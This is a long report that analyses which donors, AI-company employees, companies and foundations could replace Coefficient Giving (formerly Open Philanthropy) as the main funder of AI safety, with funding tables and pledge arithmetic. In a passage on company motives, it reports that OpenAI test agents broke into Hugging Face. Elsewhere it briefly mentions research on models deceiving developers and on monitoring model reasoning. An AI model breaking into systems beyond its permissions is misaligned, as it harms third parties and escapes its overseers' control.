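# Who could replace Open Philanthropy if it reduced its AI safety funding

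## Open Philanthropy's place in AI safety funding

Open Philanthropy, which changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is an American organization that advises wealthy donors and makes grants. It is the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, the work of keeping advanced AI systems from doing serious harm. That work includes research on making such systems behave as their developers intend and containing them when they don't, tests for dangerous abilities, policy proposals, and training for newcomers. Some of it happens at the companies that develop the most capable models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Much of the rest happens at nonprofits that have little to sell and depend on grants. Open Philanthropy began making those grants in 2015.

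Coefficient Giving has announced no large cut to its AI safety funding, whether sudden, gradual or limited to some kinds of work. In autumn 2026, its AI safety budget was on course to almost triple within the year. On November 30, in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, Reid (2026) announced $3.5 billion in new money for global health and explained that the main donors want to spend faster overall, which is weaker, indirect evidence about AI safety. The question of a successor is therefore hypothetical, but it matters because so much of the field's money comes from one funder.

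### Who pays and who decides

Most of the money belongs to Dustin Moskovitz, who co-founded Facebook and later the software company Asana, and his wife, Cari Tuna. They give through a foundation called Good Ventures, which has no staff. In an interview for Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, Tuna said that she and Moskovitz built a separate team with GiveWell, a charity evaluator, so that other donors could also use the team's research. That team became Open Philanthropy, which became an independent organization in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017).

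Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure* lists several bodies that award the grants: a public charity, a social welfare organization, the Good Ventures Foundation, and donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts to which donors give irrevocably, taking the tax deduction immediately and recommending grants later. Most of the staff who investigate and recommend grants work for a separate entity, Coefficient Giving LLC. The two main donors, Tuna and Moskovitz, hold two of the four seats on its board, which Tuna chairs. The other members are GiveWell's co-founder, Elie Hassenfeld, and the chief executive, Alexander Berger.

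In practice, Moskovitz and Tuna seem to decide how much to spend and set the outer limits, while the staff choose the grants. Reid attributes the current acceleration mainly to the couple's own wish. Good Ventures also declines some grants that the staff think are outstanding. Within those limits, the staff have a lot of discretion. Tuna told Stanford PACS that for years she did not share her colleagues' sense of urgency about AI safety but trusted their judgment anyway.

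Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that it directed over $1 billion across all its causes in 2025. Over $200 million of that came from donors other than Good Ventures, more than twice what they gave in 2024. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) reports that its staff had advised over 20 individual donors on AI safety by October 2025. So if Moskovitz and Tuna stopped paying, Coefficient Giving would not automatically close. Its grantmakers, who find, judge and recommend grants, could work for other donors if somebody paid their salaries. A successor might therefore need to replace the money, the staff, or both.

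### How large the commitments are

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026, according to its September 2026 post *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, about as much as in all of 2025. Berger had warned in his March letter that AI giving might not rise dramatically in 2026, because his staff might spend their time starting new organizations that would absorb money later.

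Other sources give different totals. The public grants database lists $324.3 million for 2025 in the Navigating Transformative AI fund and $85.0 million in a fund for opportunities in global catastrophic risks. Manifund, an online platform for charitable grants, uses the sum of the two, $409.3 million, in its *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*. That sum may be too high, because the catastrophic-risk fund may include grants unrelated to AI. But the database also omits some spending, since Coefficient Giving reports $351 million for technical safety, security and field-building, which is more than the database shows for the entire AI fund.

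The gap is far wider for 2026. The two funds together had listed only $286.9 million by mid-October, and Manifund names several grants missing from those listings, including $160 million for a new alignment research organization called Resolution. According to the figures in Berger's letter, funding for technical safety research alone, excluding security and field-building, rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025.

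*Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), an interview with Berger, reports that Coefficient Giving was on track to give away $2 billion across all causes in 2026. About half of that is for GiveWell's global health recommendations, according to TNW's *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026). That leaves roughly $1 billion for everything else, which includes over $1 billion for AI safety, over $150 million for biosecurity, and a growing program on farm animals. These figures cannot all measure the same thing. The most likely explanation is that commitments count every year of a multi-year grant in the year it is approved, while the total given away is closer to what is paid out that year. If so, a successor would have to find somewhat less than $1 billion in any one year, at least at first.

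### The replacement arithmetic

Manifund's November 1, 2026 bulletin is the most convenient source for working out how much of the field's money Coefficient Giving supplies. The amounts below are in millions of dollars, and a dash means that Manifund gives no figure.

| Funder | What it is | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Coefficient Giving | Adviser and funder, mainly with Moskovitz and Tuna's money | 409 | 1,000 |
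| OpenAI Foundation | Nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | Adviser to major donors, with some funds of its own | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | Swiss nonprofit funder | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | UK body that pools money from over a dozen donors | – | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Grant rounds for Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype, and since 2026 for Moskovitz | 35 | 64 |
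| Lightcone Commons | Shared grant rounds for several funders, new in 2026 | 0 | 45 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Multi-donor fund for urgent gaps | 15 | 40 |
| Schmidt Sciences | Science foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt | 10 | 20 |
| BlueDot Impact | Training organization that also makes small grants | 0 | 11 |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | Fund of the German investor Jan Beckers | – | 10 |
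| Manifund | Platform for public grants | 6 | 8 |
| Transformative AI Fund | Successor to the Long-Term Future Fund | 1.2 | 4 |
| **Total** | | **566** | **1,852** |

Coefficient Giving's share of the listed funding is about 72% for 2025 (409 ÷ 566) and about 54% for 2026 (1,000 ÷ 1,852). To cover a complete withdrawal, the other funders on the list would have had to multiply their 2025 giving by 3.6. On the 2026 figures, they would have to slightly more than double their giving to replace all of Coefficient Giving's money, or increase it by nearly 60% to replace half.

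The fall in Coefficient Giving's share from 72% to 54% depends on uncertain figures for other funders. Their combined total rises from $157 million to $852 million, and four of them account for about four-fifths of the increase. The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is Manifund's estimate, and by November the foundation had not published a list of its grants for making society resilient to AI. Longview's $200 million was a target in hiring materials that it has since taken down. Macroscopic plans to give "up to" $100 million, and its focus areas include animal welfare. Astralis had raised over $60 million by August and hoped to reach $100 million. Excluding the OpenAI Foundation's estimate, Coefficient Giving's share is 62%, and if Longview also only repeats its 2025 giving, the share is 68%.

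Some money in the table may also be counted twice. Moskovitz is paying $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round, which Coefficient Giving's $1 billion may already include. Even if it doesn't, the money comes from the same fortune and would not help if that fortune shrank. Coefficient Giving's share of the total is 55 or 56% either way. BlueDot Impact also passes on grants while getting part of its income from Coefficient Giving. Manifund describes the $1 billion as an allocation to catastrophic risks. If over $150 million of that goes to biosecurity, Coefficient Giving's share of AI safety funding would be about 50%, although its own post puts AI safety above $1 billion without biosecurity.

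The missing funders are harder to adjust for. The table omits governments and AI companies' spending on their own safety teams. It also omits some philanthropic sources, such as the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that gave about $7 million in 2025, and the chipmaker Nvidia, which in October 2026 promised computing power worth $250 million over five years for research in Britain. A rough check suggests that the omissions could be large. In the October 2025 essay, Open Philanthropy estimated that climate philanthropy, at $9–15 billion in 2023, was about 20 times what philanthropists gave to AI safety and security in 2024. That implies $450–750 million for AI in 2024, when the field was smaller, while Manifund's list shows $566 million for 2025. Either the list omits a lot of funding or Open Philanthropy defined the field more broadly. The 72% figure is probably nearer the top of the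 plausible range than the middle, at least as a share of all philanthropic funding.

### What the money comes with

Coefficient Giving provides grantees with several things that a donor with a billion dollars would still lack. One is multi-year general support, which an organization may spend as it sees fit. BlueDot Impact received $25.6 million on those terms in 2025. A typical call for research proposals instead funds a defined project. One that Schmidt Sciences ran in 2026 with Google DeepMind and other partners offered up to $1 million for a project of one or two years. Such a grant can pay for an experiment, but it is much less useful to an organization that has to offer permanent jobs to people whom AI companies would pay millions of dollars a year. Berger describes this competition for staff in his letter.

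Good grantmaking judgment is harder to acquire than money. By Manifund's count, 43 of Coefficient Giving's 119 grant staff work on AI teams, where they decide which of many similar-looking proposals to fund. That skill is scarce everywhere, including at Coefficient Giving. In a September post, it named staff time as the main limit on its growth, and in 2025 it lost several of its longest-serving AI strategists. Berger wrote that a good theoretical paper on using AI for safety research is still a long way from a funding plan.

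The staff also make grants faster than they used to. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the investigator. Coefficient Giving once approved $10 million for a mathematicians' institute 12 days after the first conversation. Few large foundations or government programs work that fast, and an organization that has just lost its main funder may not be able to wait long for new funding.

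A successor would also need to help start organizations, since many good recipients don't exist until a funder helps create them. In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 to a summer program that some students around Stanford were running on the side. Its first formal cohort had five fellows. The program, now called ML Alignment & Theory Scholars (MATS), runs several cohorts a year of around 100 people each and reports that over 80% of its alumni work in AI safety and security. Since September 2026 the funder has been looking for more founders through Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind*, which offers from $200,000 to more than $200 million. Berger concedes that such grantmaking takes far more labor per dollar at the beginning, so a new donor in a hurry would be tempted to fund established organizations instead.

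Lastly, a funder of AI safety has to be willing to look odd. Berger told Smith that AI safety seemed "really weird" to people when Open Philanthropy took it up. He said philanthropy is the right source of support for causes that have a strong ethical argument but no majority or market behind them, though he still considers the weirdness a drawback. The willingness to look odd also has limits. Good Ventures narrowed its scope in 2024, and the October 2025 essay mentions conservative policy groups as possible grantees that may not suit it. A successor could conceivably be more tolerant than Open Philanthropy.

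### Four ways the money could go

How hard the replacement would be depends a great deal on how the money left.

In an abrupt stop, new grants end with little or no notice. Organizations near a renewal date would be worst placed, since those with longer left on multi-year grants would have more time to find other funding. The obvious successors might also be unable to give. After Anthropic's stock market listing, many of its employees, the most discussed group of future donors, cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, as KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* explains. An abrupt stop seems the least likely of the four, given what the donors say about their plans.

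An announced taper would spread the same loss over several years and let grantees look for other money or shrink in an orderly way. Something like it may come eventually. Tuna said in 2026 that she and Moskovitz were approaching a spend-down rate, a pace of giving that would eventually use up their fortune, but nobody has set a date. Coefficient Giving's stated aim for AI safety is to keep growing while good opportunities last. The "temporary surge" it describes in *Request for Proposals* (Budiman, 2026) refers to an increase in global health funding.

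Coefficient Giving says it is expanding now partly because it expects a wave of new donors and wants organizations to be ready for them. If fewer arrive than it expects, the field will have hired and planned for money that never came, and any later taper in Coefficient Giving's funding would start from a much higher level.

Good Ventures can do serious damage by narrowing the scope of its AI safety funding, even if the total rises. If it drops certain subjects, methods or political positions, organizations in those areas lose their main source of income. The lost funding may be small enough for a single other donor to replace, but that donor must be willing to support work that Good Ventures found unattractive, so there could be few candidates.

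Unlike other cuts, one forced by lost wealth could also reduce what replacement donors are able to give. Moskovitz and Tuna's money comes mainly from Facebook, but they also have some direct exposure to AI. Fortune's *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife* (2025) reports that they moved a $500 million stake in Anthropic into a nonprofit vehicle. The next tier of donors depends much more heavily on AI shares. TNW argues that outside scrutiny of AI is coming to depend on the valuations of the companies under scrutiny, so a fall in share prices would shrink its budget just as the need for it grew. The new donors' funding is indeed vulnerable in this way, but whether the need would grow depends on why prices fell. Scrutiny would become more urgent after a serious accident, but some of it might become less urgent if prices fell because AI had stopped improving.

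### Open Philanthropy's own case for company

Open Philanthropy was asking for more funders before any of this growth. Its October 2025 essay gives four reasons. Some excellent grants fall outside what Good Ventures will fund. Policy groups need donors who fit their setting, so a right-of-center group benefits from visibly right-of-center money and a European group from European money. A dominant funder has blind spots that independent donors can correct. The field also has too little money for the size of the risks. Open Philanthropy concluded from these reasons that it could typically recommend grants to outside donors that were 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grant, meaning the last grant Good Ventures would still think worth making.

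Part of the advantage comes from what the essay calls an implicit match. Many top grantees want only a minority of their funding to come from any one source. Suppose an organization will take no more than half its budget from Good Ventures. If others give it $2 million, it can accept $2 million from Good Ventures, and each additional dollar from others lets it accept another from Good Ventures. If Good Ventures withdrew, an organization that had kept to this limit would lose at most half its income, while one that never found other donors could lose nearly everything.

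The 2-to-5 range deserves some caution. Open Philanthropy published it while recruiting donors and did not show a calculation. The figure also predates the 2026 expansion, which may have changed Good Ventures' marginal grants. It applies to a few donors filling gaps around a very large funder that stays in place, so it is not an estimate of how well a billion dollars of replacement money would do. If Coefficient Giving left, its best grants would need new funders as well as its marginal ones. The first replacement dollars might therefore achieve even more than the range implies, but the last few hundred million would have to go to much more ordinary work.

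The essay gives one small example of another funder filling a gap left by Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy admits it was slow to see that better AI models had made technical safety research more worthwhile. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund was already paying for some of that research before Open Philanthropy scaled up in 2025. The fund gave away roughly $15 million in 2025, under 4% of what Manifund lists for Coefficient Giving.

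## Donors made rich by AI company shares

Anthropic's founders and employees are the most obvious people to replace Good Ventures, because they have far more money and many of them already worry about AI. The company sold its first public shares at $83 each on November 18, 2026, and trading began on the Nasdaq the next day. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that this price valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, including shares that employees and others have a right to receive but do not yet hold. By November 23, after some large swings, the shares had reached $87.64, making the company worth roughly $1.6 trillion.

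The seven founders say they will give away 80% of their shares, and about half of the staff have joined a program for pledging shares to charity. A very small part of this wealth would cover the roughly $1 billion that Coefficient Giving is committing to AI safety in 2026. Whether the new donors give that much to AI safety depends on what they want to fund and how soon they start.

### Why they might outgive Good Ventures

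At the November 23 price, the founders' promise is worth about $118 billion. Moskovitz's fortune was about $10 billion in early 2026, judging by a comparison in *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, published by Transformer, which Coefficient Giving funds. If the founders gave away their $118 billion evenly over 20 years, they would give $5.9 billion a year, almost three times what Coefficient Giving was on track to give to all causes in 2026. Employees' pledges and the company's matching gifts could add $3.5 billion a year. Anthropic said in October that these promises and a new company fund would dedicate roughly 20% of its shares to the public good, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock*.

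Most newly rich people would need a lot of persuading to fund AI safety. Even Tuna, who has funded it for a decade, for years did not share her colleagues' urgency. By contrast, the dangers of AI were a large part of why Anthropic's founders started a company. They left OpenAI in 2021 after disagreements with its executives over how to build AI, according to Mint's *Meet the five Anthropic co-founders who own more shares than CEO*.

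Several of them also have links to effective altruism, a movement that took up AI safety early and urges people to give where their money does the most good. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell and Open Philanthropy, works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Her brother Dario, who is chief executive, and Jack Clark, another founder, have publicly pledged at least 10% of their income to effective charities. Donors like these could ask people they already know for advice and would not need years to learn the field.

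Anthropic's links to effective altruism are weaker than a list of names makes them look. The Amodeis have distanced themselves from the movement, and most of the staff may have little to do with it. Transformer counted nearly 30 Anthropic employees who registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in February 2026. That was more than twice the combined number from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab, but probably only one or two percent of Anthropic's workforce.

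The donors' expectations about AI also give them a reason to hurry. Someone who thinks AI will transform the world within a few years should value a safety grant in 2027 far more than one in 2047. The Associated Press reports that Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy at the Urban Institute, sees a sense of "extreme peril" and great promise in this new wealth, and thinks this sense should make the donors act more urgently than earlier ones did.

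But the same expectations are a reason to keep the shares. An employee who thinks Anthropic will be worth five times as much in 2030 can hope to give five times as much by waiting. Before the listing, buyers reportedly struggled to find employees willing to sell, which suggests many expected the price to rise. A donor who believes in short timelines therefore has to judge whether safety work will still be useful once the shares have risen in value.

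The case is weaker for OpenAI. It had not listed its shares by late November 2026, its founders have announced no joint promise like Anthropic's, and the largest charitable stake in the company belongs to the OpenAI Foundation. But its employees have also sold billions of dollars' worth of shares, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, has signed the Giving Pledge, a promise by very rich people to give away most of their wealth. Woo reported in *What the Anthropic IPO Could Mean for Shrimp Welfare* that charities were talking to potential donors among AI employees ahead of both companies' listings, so OpenAI's staff could still become a useful second source of funding.

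### How a share becomes a grant

Employees at companies like Anthropic typically receive shares that become theirs in stages over several years. When Anthropic's employees pledge some of their shares to charity, the company adds shares of its own. Canelakes reports that, according to the plan documents Anthropic filed with its listing, the company gives three shares for each one that a longer-serving employee pledges and one for each that a newer employee pledges. In 2022, Anthropic advertised jobs with a three-to-one match on up to half of an employee's shares. The limit for people who joined from 2025 onward is reportedly a quarter.

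The match looks fairly dependable. Anthropic has reserved more than 550 million shares to match pledges that employees made before September 30, 2026, according to UA.News' *Anthropic IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, citing TechCrunch. Weinberg's *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* reported that the company had shown prospective investors a non-cash expense reflecting the coming donations. The matching shares carry no vote, but Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), filed before the listing, states that shares of this class generally turn into ordinary voting shares when the holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer. A charity should therefore be able to sell them at the market price.

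Many employees will probably use a donor-advised fund, and Anthropic has partnered with Daffy, which provides them. An employee cannot take a gift back from such a fund, but the money may take decades to reach a working charity. American law generally requires private foundations to pay out about 5% of their assets each year but has no such rule for donor-advised funds. Employees also have a strong tax reason to move shares into a fund in a high-income year, but none to move the money out again. Donations could therefore stall most easily in these funds, even if every donor keeps their promises.

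Before the listing, employees had few chances to sell their shares. In February 2026, less than two weeks after a funding round that valued Anthropic at $380 billion, the company let current and former employees sell up to $6 billion worth of shares, and they could donate the proceeds immediately. The listing created a far larger market, but most holders cannot sell during a lock-up of up to 180 days. The lock-up ends by mid-May 2027, and first-quarter results could end it earlier.

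The founders have to wait longest. Their lock-up lasts up to 365 days from November 18, 2026, although some of their shares are released after around 180 days and the lock-up could end early after third-quarter results. They could also save a lot of tax by spreading their gifts over many years. American donors can generally deduct gifts of appreciated shares only up to 30% of their income for the year, carrying any excess forward for five years. Each founder is worth over $20 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype*, but may have a small income by comparison until they sell.

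Once the money is available, someone still has to choose the recipients. Kumar Garg, the president of Renaissance Philanthropy, which matches donors with scientific projects, told the Associated Press that spending philanthropic money well is hard and doesn't happen automatically. A founder who sells shares in late 2027 and then hires a small team might well not make the first large grants until 2028 or 2029.

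### What the founders' promise could pay for

In March 2026, Transformer used an estimate from Forbes that each of the seven founders held about 1.8% of Anthropic. At the $380 billion valuation, the promise to give away 80% comes to:

7 × 1.8% × 80% × $380 billion ≈ $38.3 billion

The same percentages at $1.6 trillion would give $161 billion. That is too high, because the founders now hold less than 1.8% each. The share counts in Anthropic's filing allow a better calculation. Mint lists six founders with between 240 and 244 million shares each. iefimerida's *Πόσο πλούσιοι θα γίνουν οι 7 συνιδρυτές της Anthropic* gives a range for all seven that starts at 232 million, which must be the holding of the remaining founder, Sam McCandlish. Together they own about 1.69 billion shares, or roughly 1.3% of the company each. At the November 23 price, the promise is worth:

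1.69 billion × $87.64 × 80% ≈ $118 billion

At the listing price of $83, this method gives $112 billion, which matches the Associated Press's figure. The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) puts the founders' combined stake at nearly $150 billion at the listing price, somewhat above the $140 billion calculated from the share counts. In October, *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) used the last private share price. The pledge's value rose by almost half in four weeks and could fall back.

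The table shows how much of the promised money the founders would have to spend on AI safety to replace $1 billion a year. The last column assumes they give away 5% of the promised amount each year.

| Valuation and holdings | Value of the promise | AI safety giving needed each year, as a share of the promise | AI safety's share of giving, at 5% a year |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| $380 billion, 1.8% each | $38 billion | 2.6% | 52% |
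| $1.5 trillion, actual share counts | $112 billion | 0.9% | 18% |
| $1.6 trillion, actual share counts | $118 billion | 0.85% | 17% |
| $1.6 trillion, 1.8% each (too high) | $161 billion | 0.6% | 12% |

The founders could spend five-sixths of their giving on other causes and still replace everything Coefficient Giving commits to AI safety. One founder's pledge is worth about $17 billion, so a single founder could replace Coefficient Giving's $1 billion by spending 6% of that pledge on AI safety each year. Neither would be possible if the founders all kept their shares for the next ten years.

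### What the other employees could give

An informal estimate from 2025, when Anthropic was worth about $60 billion, put its employees' giving at $90 million a year. It assumed that 20% of employees would give away 20% of their shares over four years. To arrive at $90 million, employees would have to own about 15% of the company:

$60 billion × 15% × 20% × 20% ÷ 4 years = $90 million a year

A one-to-one match would double this to $180 million, and a three-to-one match would raise it to $360 million. At the time, at least one reader thought the assumptions about participation were very optimistic.

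At $1.6 trillion, the same formula gives $2.4 billion a year before any match. The second row of the table below shows this new starting point. Each of the next four rows changes one assumption, and the last row combines several pessimistic ones. Amounts are in billions of dollars a year and cover all causes.

| Assumptions | No match | One-to-one match | Three-to-one match |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
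| 2025 estimate, at $60 billion | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| Same assumptions, at $1.6 trillion | 2.4 | 4.8 | 9.6 |
| Employees own 10%, not 15% | 1.6 | 3.2 | 6.4 |
| 50% of employees give, not 20% | 6.0 | 12.0 | 24.0 |
| They give 10% of their shares, not 20% | 1.2 | 2.4 | 4.8 |
| They take 10 years, not 4 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 3.8 |
| Employees own 10%, and 10% of them give 10% over 10 years | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.64 |

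If a quarter of the giving went to AI safety, the field would receive $600 million a year under the second row's assumptions without a match, and $1.2 billion with a one-to-one match. Under the last row's assumptions, the giving would not replace Coefficient Giving's money even if every dollar went to AI safety.

The participation rate in that last row now looks too low, since about half of the employees have joined the matching program. TechCrunch estimated that, at $95 a share, they had pledged about $23 billion in stock, which would bring about $53 billion in matches. At $87.64 a share, the pledges are worth about $21 billion and the matches about $49 billion. The employees' pledges are about 1.3% of the company, about twice the 0.6% in the 2025 estimate of their giving over four years.

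The $23 billion is an outside estimate, but Anthropic's reserve of 550 million shares puts rough limits on it, assuming the reserve exactly covers the matches the company owes. Employees would have pledged about 183 million shares, worth $16 billion on November 23, if every match were three-to-one, and 550 million shares, worth $48 billion, if every match were one-to-one. TechCrunch's estimate is near the lower end, as expected if long-serving employees made most of the pledges.

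Together, the pledges and matches come to about $70 billion. Spread over ten years, that is $7 billion a year, and replacing Coefficient Giving's AI safety funding would take 14% of it. Over 20 years, it would take 29%. So the employees could probably replace that funding without the founders' help, provided they keep their pledges and the money does not stay in donor-advised funds for too long.

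A much larger estimate comes from Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe, who calculated in May 2026 that the valuations of the leading American AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year in intended philanthropy. That figure covers every cause, and people may not give all they intend to, so it is little help in estimating how much AI safety would get.

### Whether they will give, and how soon

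None of the founders has to give anything. Anthropic's filing describes their pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders have not settled the timing, amounts or recipients. The employees' pledges seem somewhat safer, because an employee with a three-to-one match who backs out of a $1 million gift deprives charities of $4 million. The total still depends on whether each employee follows through. The only shares that donors cannot take back are those already in donor-advised funds or other charities.

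Very rich people have a poor record of giving quickly. Critics of the Giving Pledge point out that most signers have yet to deliver (Fore 2026, *Anthropic’s billionaire cofounders are giving away 80% of their wealth*). Soskis thinks that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". David Callahan, who founded the news site Inside Philanthropy, told Transformer that many of the mega-rich give little early on, partly because they are busy. That is surely true of Anthropic's founders, who are running one of the fastest-growing companies in history.

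Callahan still expects them to keep their promises eventually. Leif Wenar, a Stanford philosopher and harsh critic of effective altruism, trusts Anthropic's employees to mostly honor theirs. Adam Nash, chief executive of Daffy, expects this generation to give sooner than earlier ones, though his company stands to gain from their accounts. These are only opinions, but Callahan and Wenar have no obvious reason to flatter Anthropic.

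Moskovitz is the best precedent for early giving. He and Tuna started Good Ventures in 2011, a year before Facebook went public, whereas most earlier technology billionaires had waited until long after their companies did. The couple still took another 15 years to reach $1 billion a year for AI safety. If the new donors took as long, they would reach that level around 2041.

The new donors could probably move faster than Open Philanthropy did. When it started, there were few AI safety organizations to fund and hardly any experienced grantmakers. The new donors would find both. They could also give through Coefficient Giving, which is seeking people who can contribute more than $250,000 a year to its funds. If Good Ventures stopped funding the program but the staff stayed, an Anthropic founder could take over funding much of it without first building a foundation.

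Newer employees may also care less about Anthropic's mission. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires*, reports that Dario Amodei has expressed concern that AI workers put money first. The company reportedly asks job candidates how they would feel if it gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero. One candidate admitted that he would be unhappy. Even if newer employees are less committed, this should reduce donations less than one might think, because people who joined before the company was famous probably own most of the pledged shares and also get the better match.

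### What they would fund

The founders may want to spend most of their money on inequality. When Amodei discussed the 80% promise in his January 2026 letter, he warned of "a level of wealth concentration that will break society" and argued that wealthy people have an obligation to help. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that at least one founder plans to donate to Trump Accounts, an American savings program for children.

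The letter about inequality does not set out how the money will be spent. The people who wrote the promise work on AI risk every day, so they might choose to fund AI safety, but founders who regard their jobs as a contribution to AI safety may feel that their money should do something different. Wenar would be enthusiastic if Anthropic's employees used their wealth to improve their own industry, since they understand it better than almost anyone.

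Global health and animal welfare also compete strongly for this money. The philosopher Peter Singer, who has influenced many donors in technology, calls the new wealth a once-in-a-lifetime opportunity to help people in extreme poverty. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, has spent months preparing for rapid growth. A donor who leaves the choice to GiveWell will fund things like malaria medicine and bed nets. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs Wild Animal Initiative, which funds research on wild animal welfare, expects "quite a bit" of new money for animal advocacy.

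TechCrunch's interviews with employees and institutions suggest that the money will probably go to AI safety research and to organizations associated with effective altruism. This is only moderately reassuring for AI safety, because those organizations include many health and animal charities. But if the founders and employees gave away 5% a year of the $188 billion that they and the company have promised, they would give $9.4 billion a year, and AI safety would need about 11% of it. Coefficient Giving's own donors devote roughly half of their 2026 giving to AI safety, so 11% seems a modest share to expect from people who work at an AI company.

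Donations from the owners of AI shares would not be spread evenly. Groups that want to stop AI development can expect very little from these donors, however much they give in total.

### What they have given so far

The staff donations that Transformer could document by March 2026 were political. Anthropic employees had given $401,250 to the campaigns of four politicians, including Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member who supports AI safety regulation. This suggests that some employees will spend their own money on AI policy, but the amount is tiny, and none of it funds research or nonprofits.

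Some Anthropic shares have already reached charities. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes two agreements that give Dario Amodei the votes of two charitable shareholders. The agreements concern control of the company and do not show that either charity has made a grant for AI safety. The Anthropic stake that Moskovitz and Tuna moved into a nonprofit could eventually pay for a great deal of safety work, but it would not be a replacement source if they were the donors cutting back.

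Donors can make grants anonymously through a donor-advised fund, so employees may have supported safety groups without any public record. Manifund's list of the field's main funders for 2026 includes none of Anthropic's founders, but it does include advisers such as Longview and Astralis, which may already be passing on some of the employees' money.

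## The AI companies and the foundations that hold their shares

The AI companies could act sooner than their employees because they don't have to wait for a lock-up to end before funding research. They already do a lot of safety research, and they could replace Coefficient Giving's money by doing more of it, by making grants to outsiders, or through two very rich bodies that hold their shares, the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund. In-house research could cover only part of what Coefficient Giving pays for, and the companies' grants are tiny. The foundation and the fund could each afford the full $1 billion a year, but neither has yet shown that it wants to spend anything like that on AI safety.

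### Why the companies look like natural successors

Safety researchers need powerful models to study, and the companies own them. An outside group can often use only the version that customers get. A company's own staff can examine a model partway through training, look up what data it learned from, and test it before release. They also have far more computing power than a nonprofit could buy, and salaries it could rarely match.

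The companies also have a commercial reason to do this work. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. California sued OpenAI in November. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the break-in one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", and blamed a culture that puts growth ahead of safety. No court has tested those claims yet, but a company facing them has good reason to pay for better control of its models, even if Moskovitz and Tuna give less.

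OpenAI can also find money quickly. About two months after the break-in, it committed $1 billion to cyberdefense, roughly what Coefficient Giving is committing to AI safety in 2026. But the money would do little for Coefficient Giving's grantees. It will provide AI tools, training and technical help to organizations that run essential services, starting in the United States, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026).

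Commercial interest also motivates some kinds of safety work more than others. A company loses customers if its models ignore instructions, so it will pay to fix this problem. It gains much less from research that helps its competitors equally, or from evidence that it should delay a profitable model. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, thinks the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly. She asks in Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* whether Anthropic and OpenAI will rethink their models' guardrails as competition grows from Chinese open-source models that will probably answer anything.

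### Research inside the companies

Much of the companies' safety work resembles work that Coefficient Giving funds. Anthropic's researchers try to trace the internal computations behind a model's answers, a field called interpretability, and test whether models will deceive their developers when given the chance. OpenAI's researchers study how to monitor a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehavior. Google DeepMind works on ways to supervise AI on tasks that people can't easily check. All three companies test new models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and use the results to choose safeguards.

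There are no comparable published figures for how many people do this work or what it costs. Any figure would depend heavily on how safety work is defined, because training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) lists safety and interpretability research among the activities that benefit the public but also have "for-profit value", and gives that value as the reason for keeping them inside the company.

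Even a very large in-house budget would not make up for a withdrawal, because the companies are already spending that money. To replace Coefficient Giving, they would have to do research they would not have done otherwise. The simplest way would be to hire people who lost their jobs at nonprofits. Hiring 200 of them, at $2 million a year each for pay and computing power, would cost $400 million a year, two and a half times what Coefficient Giving committed to technical safety research in 2025. The companies could probably afford it, but they would choose the people whose work was most useful for their own models. The new staff would gain access to those models but lose much of their freedom to choose topics, publish results and study competitors.

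The companies already hire many people who got their early training in programs funded by philanthropy, such as MATS. If those programs closed, the companies would have a reason to train more people themselves. Anthropic already runs a fellowship in which its staff supervise newcomers' safety research for several months, and it has hired some of the fellows. But graduates can work anywhere, so each company would benefit if a competitor paid for the training instead. The companies are therefore unlikely to replace all of the lost training.

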